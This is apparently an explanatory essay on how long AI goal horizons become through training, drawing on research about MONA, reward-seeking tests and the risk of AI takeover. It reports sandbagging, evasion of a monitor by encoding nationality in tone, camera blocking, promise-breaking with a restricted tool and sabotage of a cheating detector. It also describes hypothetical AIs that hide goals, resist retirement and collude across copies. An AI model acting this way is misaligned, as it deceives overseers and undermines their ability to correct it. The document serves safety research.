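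Delay within a task usually doesn't reduce the reward. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training language models for long tasks, explains that the reward typically comes only at the end and that developers don't discount it. This kind of training therefore rewards a horizon that cuts off sharply at the end of the task, rather than one with a steady discount rate.

### What counts as an episode

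Carlsmith uses "incentivized episode" for the stretch of time that a training update responds to. He distinguishes it from the intuitive episode, a natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode and reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Developers often make the two match, for example by resetting everything between tasks so that nothing the model does in one can affect the next.

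Developers may think they are training a myopic AI when they aren't, if what they call an episode is shorter than the incentivized episode. Language models are trained to predict the next word or part of a word in existing text. The computation a model does for one word also feeds into its predictions of later words, and training adjusts it to help with those too. The incentivized episode is therefore longer than a single prediction, though it might seem natural to call each prediction an episode. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a model attempts the same task several times and can look back at all its earlier attempts. The paper calls each attempt an episode. If the training reward depends on how the whole series goes, the model has an incentive to use an early attempt to explore, even if that attempt scores badly, and the incentivized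 episode is the whole series.

The length of training limits the horizons it can reward. If training runs from the start of January to the start of July, no update can respond to anything that happens more than six months after the action that caused it.

Even with that limit, the boundary isn't perfectly sharp. Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who can foresee exactly how many gold coins an action will eventually bring in and rewards the action immediately. The updates would be the same as if the coins had already arrived. He doesn't count predicted consequences as part of the incentivized episode, but notes that rewards based on predictions are one way to train long-horizon AIs using short episodes.

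### A game against the next day's agent

It can be hard to tell how long the incentivized episode is. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that each day can either take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If the incentivized episode is one day, the agent should learn to take. If it learns to give, training is rewarding it for effects after that day.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already tested simple agents on a similar game with smaller payoffs. Giving lowered the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next, so an agent that always gave earned half a point more per round than one that always took. But they set the discount so that only the current round's reward counted, which should have made the agents take.

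Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method learned to take. This method makes an action more or less likely depending on the reward that came with it. The agent couldn't see whether it had just received a gift, so gifts raised the average reward for giving and taking equally. Taking therefore had the higher average reward, by the half point that an agent lost by giving.

Some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, learned to give. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards received with each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. An agent that usually gives receives a gift in most rounds, and those gifts mostly count toward the average for giving. If it switches to taking for a while, the gifts stop and the average for taking falls. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up giving most of the time, at rates of 80 to 90% in the clearest cases. The habit persisted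 when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

To get these results, Krueger and colleagues gave the agents a false memory of a bad result from taking and started them off with a gift. Without a starting point like this, the agents always learned to take. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm designed to be myopic can reward foresight, but not that it usually will.

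The third method, population-based training, trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It produced giving more reliably, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. Although selection used only the latest round's reward, an agent that gives has probably just received its own earlier gift, so it tends to score well and get copied. Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented this by moving the agents between copies of the game after every round, so that each gift went to a different agent.

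The same effect appeared in a simulated news site, where the AI predicted which articles users would click on. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of people using the site. Moving the AIs around didn't fix the problem there.

Developers of large models also select between versions, for instance by trying several training methods and keeping the one that works best. Carlsmith expects this selection to have much less influence than the direct updates. But developers can base it on results that arrive long after the updates, such as whether customers renewed their contracts, so it might matter more for goals that last months than for goals that last minutes.

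All of these agents were tiny. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, one of the researchers proposes training a language model on the game with myopic rewards. If it learned to give, he would consider that fairly strong evidence that the model was dangerous. A capable model might recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data. A commenter points out that a model that gives could also be imitating a character who plans ahead. No results from such a test seem to have appeared.

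### What makes the rewarded horizon longer

The simplest way to lengthen the incentivized episode is to give models longer tasks. Barber and Denain found growing interest in such tasks, including complete office jobs that involve several programs. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicts that as AI companies exhaust the easier tasks, they will turn to ones that take hours or days to give feedback, such as scientific and robotics tasks.

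Developers can't lengthen tasks at will, because a model has to succeed sometimes to learn. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The longest tasks useful for training therefore get longer as models improve, and training on them improves the models further.

Feedback from real outcomes, such as a company's profits, could stretch the episode to months or years, but Carlsmith points out that there isn't time to train a model over many year-long attempts. A developer could run thousands of copies at once, but they would all finish together, so the model would learn from only one round a year.

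Developers can get around this by revising rewards later. A model that writes a marketing plan in an hour might get a provisional score straight away, then a correction after three months of sales and another after a year, while training continues at full speed. But the corrections would extend the incentivized episode for that hour's work to three months and then to a year. They have to change the same model or one built from it, so they could reward long horizons only if developers kept updating their models instead of training new ones from scratch.

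Continual training, in which developers keep updating a model while people use it, would make that easier. The training period would then last as long as the model's working life, which would raise the limit on the length of the incentivized episode but wouldn't by itself make episodes longer. If each update responded only to the conversation that had just ended, the model would still be learning from very short episodes, even after years of updates.

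A simulation can also compress months into a much shorter time. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), AIs buy fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. If the AI fails to deliver what a restaurant has ordered, the restaurant orders less for weeks afterwards. The AI gets a single score, based on the profit at the end of the quarter.

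The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, by starting it between day 60 and day 85 of quarters that stronger models had already played. It ran the business until the quarter ended, so each attempt lasted 5 to 30 simulated days. It got a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the stronger model had, and 0 otherwise. Half of the groups of four attempts taught it nothing, because all four got the same reward.

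On a business it had never seen, the trained model switched off its protection of customers about once a quarter, compared with almost six times a quarter before training. The share of quarters in which it lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Its average profit rose by about $1,500, but the standard error was about $1,100, so the gain could be chance. Training also consisted of only four updates. These results are reasonable evidence that rewards can teach a model to keep a commitment for weeks, but weak evidence that rewards make it better at business.

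The scoring also counted effects after the end of the quarter. To stop AIs from running the business down in the last few days, the grader subtracted an estimate of the sales the business would lose over the following 28 days because of unhappy customers. Developers who want an AI to leave things in good order will often need a similar adjustment, which will reward the AI for predicted effects beyond its deadline, as in Carlsmith's example of the supervisor and the coins.

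### How close are training tasks to the lower edge?

AI companies don't seem to publish how long their training tasks run, so any comparison with the band is rough. Interconnects describes tasks with feedback after hours or days as the next step, which suggests that most current tasks are shorter. In the basic model of the band, an AI with a sharp cutoff needs a horizon of at least 7.5 months for a seizure of power to be worthwhile. That is about 230 times as long as a one-day task, or nearly eight doublings. If the seizure took only one month, the minimum would be 1.3 months, about five doublings from a one-day task.

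The longest attempts that Bansal and colleagues used for training lasted 30 simulated days, which is close to that lower figure. But the model makes up to 60 queries and orders each morning and then the simulation skips to the next morning, so a simulated day isn't equivalent to a calendar day. A model trained this way might learn to care about the next month, the next 1,800 actions or the end of the job, and the rewards in the simulation don't distinguish between them.

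Today's leading models are also bad at acting on delayed consequences. Bansal and colleagues tested 16 of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and only three made more money on average than a fixed rule for buying inventory. In 323 quarters in which failed deliveries shrank later orders, the models noted the connection 21% of the time, and under 4% of the time they protected all their customers within three days of noting it. The models could see that profit would fall, so this looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of concern, and it is weak evidence about their goal horizons. It does suggest that models could still learn a lot from training on tasks like these, and developers have a commercial reason to train them this way.

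### Keeping the rewarded horizon short

Carlsmith suggests training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk of scheming, but many useful jobs are long. In *MONA*, Google DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which trains AIs to do long jobs while rewarding them one step at a time.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm adjusts each action according to everything that follows from it in the episode. If *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, *r*₂ the reward for the next and so on, then without discounting it tries to maximise

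*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

MONA drops the later rewards and replaces them with *a*₁, an overseer's judgment of how useful the current step will be for the rest of the job. The algorithm then tries to maximise only

*r*₁ + *a*₁.

The AI can still learn to make long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing by setting up a trick that would earn reward later, because later rewards don't affect the training of the current step.

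Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded according to those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower in training, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than those of an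 otherwise identical Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

In the third setting, a camera monitored an agent that had to push one block into a hole on a small grid. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera's view first. The researchers varied how many steps of later reward the training took into account. The longer this horizon was, the more likely the agent was to block the camera. But when the overseer's judgment was poor, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job at all. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the rewarded horizon affects whether an agent tampers with supervision. However, the grid is a toy problem, and the two tests with language models had only two steps each.

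Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training, almost by definition, because it can't teach an AI a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. Their example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. For this reason they don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct. They didn't measure how much performance a large commercial model would lose, which is what a company would most want to know.

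The method also has gaps. An AI can still cheat within a single step, so developers have to keep steps short enough that no single one could do serious harm. The overseer has to judge each step without seeing how it turns out. When the researchers instead had a frozen copy of a model finish the job and based approval on the results, the trick with nationality came back.

A reward-seeker produced by such training would probably care only about its current step, so it would have little chance of taking over. Redwood Research thinks such an AI would be just as useful as other reward-seekers. But MONA controls the incentives that rewards create, not the goals an AI ends up with. An overseer who approves steps because they should raise next year's profits is still teaching the AI to behave as if it cared about next year.

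### Will companies want AIs that pursue results over months?

People already pay others to pursue results over months, so they will probably want AIs that do the same. Carlsmith expects strong pressure to build AIs that pursue goals such as making a company as profitable as possible within a year. Safety work creates some of this pressure too. A company that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years.

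Carlsmith argues that getting a long-term result doesn't always require an AI that cares about the long term. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally by the end of next year and has an AI that cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise good next steps that they couldn't have thought of themselves, the AI earns the most reward by suggesting a good step each time. He thinks much of the research needed to make AI safe could work like this, since finding bugs, running short experiments and drafting papers don't take long and people can check the results.

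The argument depends on the person judging the AI's suggestions well. If the suggestions only look good, the plan will fail, though Carlsmith notes that a failed plan is different from a plan designed to help AIs take over. A company that has to approve every step may also move more slowly than a rival whose AI runs the whole project, and the rival's customers may not care how its AI was trained. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks people may well train AIs with long-term goals even if they don't need to.

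### What direct reward alone predicts

If AIs cared only about what training directly rewarded, their horizons would get longer as their training tasks did. Their horizons would start at hours or days, far below the intermediate band, and reach it once tasks with feedback after several months became common. If takeovers could happen faster, the band would start at shorter horizons, so AIs would reach it sooner.

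Training on real outcomes would be unlikely to give AIs horizons beyond the top of the band, which is 12.5 years in the basic model, because no developer is likely to spend that long training one model. Simulations are a possible exception, since an AI could run a company for twenty simulated years in much less real time. But few of the tasks people pay for take that long.

An AI with a horizon just inside the band would have only a weak reason to seize power, and a fixed deadline would also limit how long it had that reason. In a one-year job, it would have a reason only during the first four and a half months, because after that it would have too little time left to benefit. In a three-year job, it would have a reason for almost two and a half years.

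## Do learned goals reach further than training rewards?

An AI whose developers reward it only for what happens within a day could still end up caring about what happens next year. Training rewards behaviour, and goals with very different horizons can produce the same behaviour on a short task. A goal that extends past the end of the episode can therefore survive training as long as the AI doesn't lose reward by acting on it. Such goals could arise in several ways, some of which would give an AI an intermediate horizon and others an unlimited one.

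### Goals without a time limit

A goal may have no time limit by default. Carlsmith imagines developers training a model to solve maths problems, with five minutes allowed for each. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal for the model to learn, and the model needn't stop caring about the solution when the five minutes are up. Similarly, some people give distant events less weight only because those events are uncertain or hard to influence.

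The longer-term goal would reduce the model's reward only if the model acted on it, for example by spending its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem eventually.

Developers could look for goals that extend beyond the training episode by offering a model a choice between a few gold coins now and more coins after the episode ends. A model that wanted coins over all time would wait for the larger number, and training could then penalise that choice. Carlsmith thinks this could work well until the model has situational awareness, which means it understands that it is an AI in training and how the training changes it. After that, the same model might take the coins now to avoid having its goal changed, and developers would learn nothing from the test. A long-term goal could also arise after a model gains situational awareness. For example, an AI scientist might gradually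 come to want to understand as much about the universe as it could.

Some people argue that simplicity also makes unlimited goals more likely, since "get coins" is a shorter instruction than "get coins by Friday". Carlsmith finds this argument weak. A model that can manage someone's calendar already has the idea of a deadline, so attaching one to a goal should add very little complexity.

Some goals have short horizons even though nobody set a time limit. For example, an AI might want each of its answers to be honest and not care what the answers lead to.

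Some goals could extend further in calendar time than they appear to, because a model may measure time in its own steps. Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about how models measure time makes beyond-episode goals more likely, since a goal stays within the episode only if it is limited to a particular stretch of calendar time.

An AI might also settle on a long-term goal by thinking about what it wants. Carlsmith suggests that training may first produce a tangle of habits and impulses, some of which vaguely favour getting coins, and that the model later makes these more coherent. Some people have come to care about the very distant future by reflecting on ethics in roughly this way. He doesn't take the comparison as strong evidence about AIs, since many capable people never reflect like this and many who do still choose short-term goals.

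An AI whose goal had no time limit would be above the band unless the upper edge had disappeared. It would have reason to wait until it no longer needed people, although a high risk of being replaced could still make it act early. An intermediate horizon seems more likely if the AI learns its timescales from people. Language models learn from human writing before anyone rewards them for completing tasks, and that writing is full of plans for the coming months and years. A model that absorbed ordinary human ambitions and their timescales could easily have a two-year horizon, though this is speculation.

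### Would training favour a longer goal?

Training might lengthen a goal because the longer one leads to better scores. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants to satisfy its curiosity during the current episode. Its curiosity sometimes distracts it from what the developers reward. Training could correct this by changing what the model is curious about, or by making it want to satisfy its curiosity over a longer period. A model that wanted to satisfy its curiosity for years, and understood that training would change it if it scored poorly, would have a reason to do what the developers rewarded.

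It isn't clear that training could find this solution. The algorithm makes tiny changes to the weights, each in a direction that improves the reward, so it would reach a long-term goal most easily if every small step towards it also improved the reward. Carlsmith doubts that a slightly longer horizon would do so, because the model might still be unable to escape modification within that time. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to the connections in his brain would turn him into someone devoted to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because people have poor intuitions about what a long series of small changes can do, as when some thought it obvious that eyes couldn't have evolved.

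The same reasoning suggests that a horizon lengthened gradually in this way would tend to stop just inside the band, if it somehow got through the long stretch where growth brings no reward. If the AI's first chance to seize power is a year away, extending its goal from a day to a week does nothing for its score. The benefit starts once the horizon extends far enough past that chance for the AI to gain from taking it, and that point is the lower edge of the band. From then on, the AI is already trying as hard as it can, so a still longer horizon wouldn't raise its score. If a single change removed the time limit altogether, the horizon would end up far above the band.

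Training could more easily strengthen an existing long-term drive. Carlsmith describes a model with many drives, one of which happens to be long-term and starts to motivate good performance. Training could then gradually give that drive more influence, because each small increase would improve the score. The drive would keep its original horizon.

Even then, the AI needn't want power. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants its developers to get pay rises and tries to score well because that would help them. This is an odd goal, but it would motivate good performance as effectively as a plan to take over. If developers tend to get rises at the end of the year, the goal would also reach well past the episode without posing much danger.

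### When an AI counts its copies as itself

A reward-seeker might care only about the reward for its current episode, or about reward for every copy of the model. Language models could start out caring about every copy's reward, because people usually write about an AI system as one thing with one name, even when thousands of copies are running. Companies that train a model to have a consistent character may reinforce this.

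There is a little evidence that learned goals reach further than training rewards. Researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks for reward, then asked it to write instructions for a system that detects such cheating. The model reasoned about how to make the instructions subtly worse, though nobody was going to use the detector on that episode. This evidence is weak because the researchers had trained the model to cheat. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it sometimes identifies with the single conversation.

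In 2026, two researchers who study reward-seekers gave tentative odds for the reward-seekers that companies are likely to release in the near future:

- 55% that the AI cares only about reward on the current episode;
- 25% that it cares about reward beyond the episode and protects that goal from training, for example by hiding it;
- 20% that it cares about reward beyond the episode but doesn't protect the goal.

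They favour the episode-only kind partly because looking after other copies can lower an AI's reward when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model finishes a task by cheating and can then earn a reward in a separate episode for honestly explaining what it did. If it cares about all its copies, it may hide the cheating so that they can keep using the trick, and it will score worse. Similarly, several copies working on the same software might spend effort on each other's parts even though each is scored only on its own.

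They also argue that training could easily turn one kind of reward-seeker into the other, because both want reward and differ only in whose reward counts. A beyond-episode reward-seeker would struggle to hide, too. An AI that wants paperclips can't make many during training, so it loses little by behaving well. One that wants reward for its copies will keep finding chances to get some, and each time it takes one, training can correct the behavior.

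Developers may unintentionally favor the kind that protects its goal. Unlike an episode-only reward-seeker, one with wider concerns cares whether it is released, so it has a reason to pass inspection. It also already pays close attention to what graders want, which is much of the skill it needs to pass. The researchers give this outcome only 25% because they doubt that near-future models will be good at protecting their goals. They give the remaining 20% to the possibility that training won't push against wider concerns at all, as it mostly doesn't when each episode runs in isolation.

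These odds are personal judgments that apply only to reward-seeking AIs, and they don't cover how long the horizon would be. An AI could care about the reward of a million copies and still care only about today. The researchers call this being myopic in calendar time and consider it a reason to expect less resistance, since such an AI won't mind if training changes its goals next week. Redwood Research similarly expects many such AIs not to care what happens in several years, because their training performance never depended on it. The 45% chance that an AI cares beyond the episode is therefore well above the chance that its horizon falls in the band.

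Caring about all its copies still makes an AI more dangerous at a given horizon, because copies that share a goal can cooperate. Cooperation might shorten the time they need to seize power, and so lower the shortest horizon at which takeover is a risk.

Such an AI might have a horizon about as long as the model stays in use. If the developer plans to retire the model after eighteen months, its copies will earn no reward after that, which would put the AI in the band. But the AI would gain even more by preventing the retirement, since its copies could then keep earning reward. The retirement date is then more a form of replacement risk than a limit on what the AI cares about. An AI that identified with every model sold under the same name would have no such date unless the company stopped using the name.

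### Punishing what developers find out later

Developers could lengthen an AI's horizon by trying to correct its short-term cheating. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay gives the example of an AI that writes software. The developer judges the code by running it and looking at what users say in the first hour. The AI learns to write good code, but it may also learn to hide faults, tamper with the logs or delete complaints.

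The developer later discovers the tampering, perhaps because customers have stopped coming back, and uses these cases in further training as examples of what not to do. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would later notice. In the second case, the developer wanted only good code but has given the AI a longer-term goal. The commenter guessed that there was a 40% chance of tampering becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

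The same thing can happen through selection, even if no individual AI changes. The commenter imagines that 5% of AIs have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. Suppose developers catch and discard half of the short-term AIs in each round of checks, while the long-term ones behave well enough to pass. After five rounds, about 63% of the remaining AIs would have long-term goals.

Redwood Research expects developers to put AIs through much the same selection. If they keep the versions that score well in training, partly by cheating, and also look honest when inspected, they favour AIs that deliberately balance the two. It sees a similar problem in "honest tests", which offer an AI a reward for revealing that it is dangerously misaligned. These tests are a good way to find an AI that cares only about its current reward, because it should accept the offer. But if developers withdraw every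 AI that confesses, the remaining AIs will include those that didn't believe the offer and those that want to be released.

This mechanism could well produce intermediate horizons. If developers look into complaints for up to a year after a job, an AI that plans to escape notice for a year does as well as one that plans to escape notice forever, so the investigations create no pressure for a longer horizon. An AI might still learn the more general lesson that nobody should ever find out, and its horizon would then have no limit.

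In the discussion, someone objected that tampering would hurt the companies that use the AI, so they would have every reason to stop it. He or she pointed out that shoddy accounting is risky and most businesses try to avoid it. Another participant replied that the quickest way to make tampering disappear is to train against the visible cases, and that each company has an incentive to do this instead of finding out why the tampering happened. He compared this to the overuse of antibiotics. The original commenter had some sympathy with the hopeful view, and thought there was a good chance companies would adopt a technical solution if a relatively easy one existed. But he also thought the problem would be easy to mess up, particularly under competition.

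The objection is strongest for tampering that does obvious damage within months. Developers are less likely to catch an AI that leaves small hidden faults, and in those cases the corrections would reward patience. Developers could avoid much of the problem by using later discoveries to improve their checks but not to train the AI, although they would then lose some of the benefit of finding the faults.

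### Goals that spread after release

An AI's horizon could also grow while people are using it. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for an AI used inside the company that developed it to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though it thinks all such ways are currently implausible. It would start with a single copy adopting an ambitious long-term goal and passing it on to others.

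A company may run so many copies that even a very rare event happens often. If one task in ten million led a copy to adopt such a goal, a hundred million tasks a day would produce ten such copies daily. Redwood suggests several possible causes. Someone might assign an unusually ambitious task. An AI that had covered up a mistake might have to hide the cover-up too, and so have more and more to lose if people found out. A reward-seeker might realise that nobody is scoring its work any more and have to decide what it wants instead.

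Copies of a model can influence each other through shared memory files, workplace chat channels and the software they work on together. If developers keep training the model on what its copies do, a goal could also spread through the weights. Redwood's example of a strange trait spreading between copies is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

A copy of an AI that cares only about its present task has no reason to recruit other copies, but one with a two-year goal does if they can help within that time. Long-term goals are therefore more likely to spread than short-term ones, even if they begin in far fewer copies. As with an infection, the number of copies with the goal would keep growing only if each one converted more than one other on average.

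Spreading wouldn't obviously favour unlimited goals over those in the band. A two-year goal gives an AI a strong motive to find help now, possibly a more urgent one than an unlimited goal does. A goal with a fixed date would stop spreading as the date approached, but a goal that always looked two years ahead could persist as long as an unlimited one. The kind of task that started the process might matter most. If a company had told a copy to double sales within three years, that copy would probably pass on something like a three-year goal.

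A small change might be enough to extend a reward-seeker's goals beyond its current episode. The two researchers who gave the odds above point out that an AI wanting reward for its current episode won't much resist coming to care about reward for other copies, because the two motives usually lead to the same action. Notes that one copy leaves for the next could gradually shift the AI from the first motive to the second, after developers have done most of their testing.

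For these reasons, Redwood warns against assuming that an AI will keep the motives it has when developers release it. It recommends limiting the ways copies can communicate unseen and checking the AI's motives throughout its use. When motives spread between copies, this also helps developers by leaving traces they can look for, such as similar odd remarks in the notes of many copies.

### What tests of current models show

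These routes are all hypotheses about goals that nobody can observe directly. The nearest evidence concerns reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave alike when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. If a model follows its grader, the two copies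 should behave differently.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete its coding task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

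The researchers found a similar trend in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided more with the grader as the run went on. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership. This makes it less likely that training simply made the models more responsive to any instruction.

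They also checked the method on models whose motives they already knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b. The team trained one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy mostly followed the authority it had learned to flatter. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

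This is good evidence that long reinforcement learning made one model pay much more attention to what its grader would reward. It provides very little evidence about how far ahead the model cared. An AI that wants a high score for its own sake and a schemer that wants one to gain influence years later would both follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seekers and don't try to distinguish them.

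The paper mentions one case that may show concern for later consequences. According to Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, the model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately handed in a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model may have cared about what happened after its work was done, or it may have expected a check to affect its present score, in which case its horizon could still be very short.

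Some of the researchers have since proposed a way to look for longer-term motives. They would change what a model believes will happen if its grader is displeased, rather than what it believes the grader likes. A model that wants good scores only as a means to something else should care less about them if it learns that graders have no power over its later plans. Researchers could also use this idea to measure a horizon, for example by teaching one copy that its grader will lose that power in a month and another that its grader will lose it in five years. If the copies behaved differently, the model would have to care about something between one month and five years away.

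The trend in o3 may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One small project can't overturn the o3 result, and the two models were trained differently. But the project suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and that researchers may learn little about the leading companies' models by studying open ones.

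### Predicting which motives training spreads

If researchers could predict which traits training makes more common, they might be able to forecast goal horizons before observing them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AIs for deception, proposes a mathematical framework for such predictions called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework aims to measure the training pressures that spread a trait, so that arguments about misaligned motives can rest on numbers instead of intuitions. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research also worked on the paper.

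A trait can spread even if no one rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait is associated with success. In a toy version of training, the reward depended only on the quality of each action. A trait with no effect on the reward spread when it was more common among the good actions and declined when it was more common among the bad ones. A trait that none of the actions displayed couldn't change.

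Training might make a model more concerned about the future even when each reward comes within the hour. This could happen if the model works more carefully, and so scores better, when it also thinks about what will happen to the work next year. If such thinking mostly wasted time, training would make it rarer. If the model never thought that far ahead during training, the rewards would have no such thinking to reinforce or discourage.

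Developers can already make some predictions of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation in which a behaviour's growth depends on how common it is before reinforcement learning starts and how much better it scores than the alternatives. Its researchers fitted a single constant to one training run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. They could also predict whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

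In the simplest case, where a behaviour's advantage stays constant, its odds grow by the same proportion with each batch of training. If they grew by 1% per batch, a behaviour that started in 1% of attempts would take roughly 460 batches to reach half of them. One that started in 0.1% would take about 690, which is only about 50% longer even though it began ten times rarer. A long goal horizon that raised scores even slightly could therefore become common from a very rare start, while one that had no effect on scores would stay about as common as it was.

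*Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking in a mathematical toy model. Working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every task, while a habit such as writing tidy code helps only in some. The model therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, even if it was very unlikely at first. As companies add new kinds of task, this would favour AIs that care about scores, whose horizons may be short. The model does not settle whether such AIs would care about one episode or about every copy's episodes.

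Researchers would have to be able to recognise a long horizon before they could use any of these methods on goal horizons. They can count how often a model breaks a promise, but its behaviour on a short task may not show whether it cares about what happens next year.

### Asking a model how much it values the future

Researchers could try to measure a horizon more directly by offering a model a choice between a smaller benefit soon and a larger one later, as psychologists do with people. A model that valued $100 now and $150 in a year equally would have a discount rate of about 0.41 per year and a horizon of roughly two and a half years, which is inside the band.

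Such an answer would be hard to interpret. The model might base it on interest rates or on a prediction of what a typical person would choose, and it may have no use for money. It might also choose its answer to look safe. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. Choices that require the model to give something up, such as time or progress on its task, would be better evidence than answers about imaginary money.

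The band calculation also assumes either a sharp cutoff or a steady discount rate, but people's concern for the future often falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose two models each give a result one year away half the weight of the same result today. The first discounts at a steady rate, so it gives a result ten years away about 0.1% of the weight it would have today. The second uses the formula 1/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the delay in years, and gives the ten-year result about 9%.

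The first model has a horizon of 1.4 years and would be inside the band. The second gives so much weight to distant results that their total value has no limit. If it expected peaceful work to continue indefinitely, it would refuse any seizure that ended its work for good. The two models would give identical answers to a question about a one-year delay. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask about delays of ten years or more and check whether the models acted on their answers when something was at stake.
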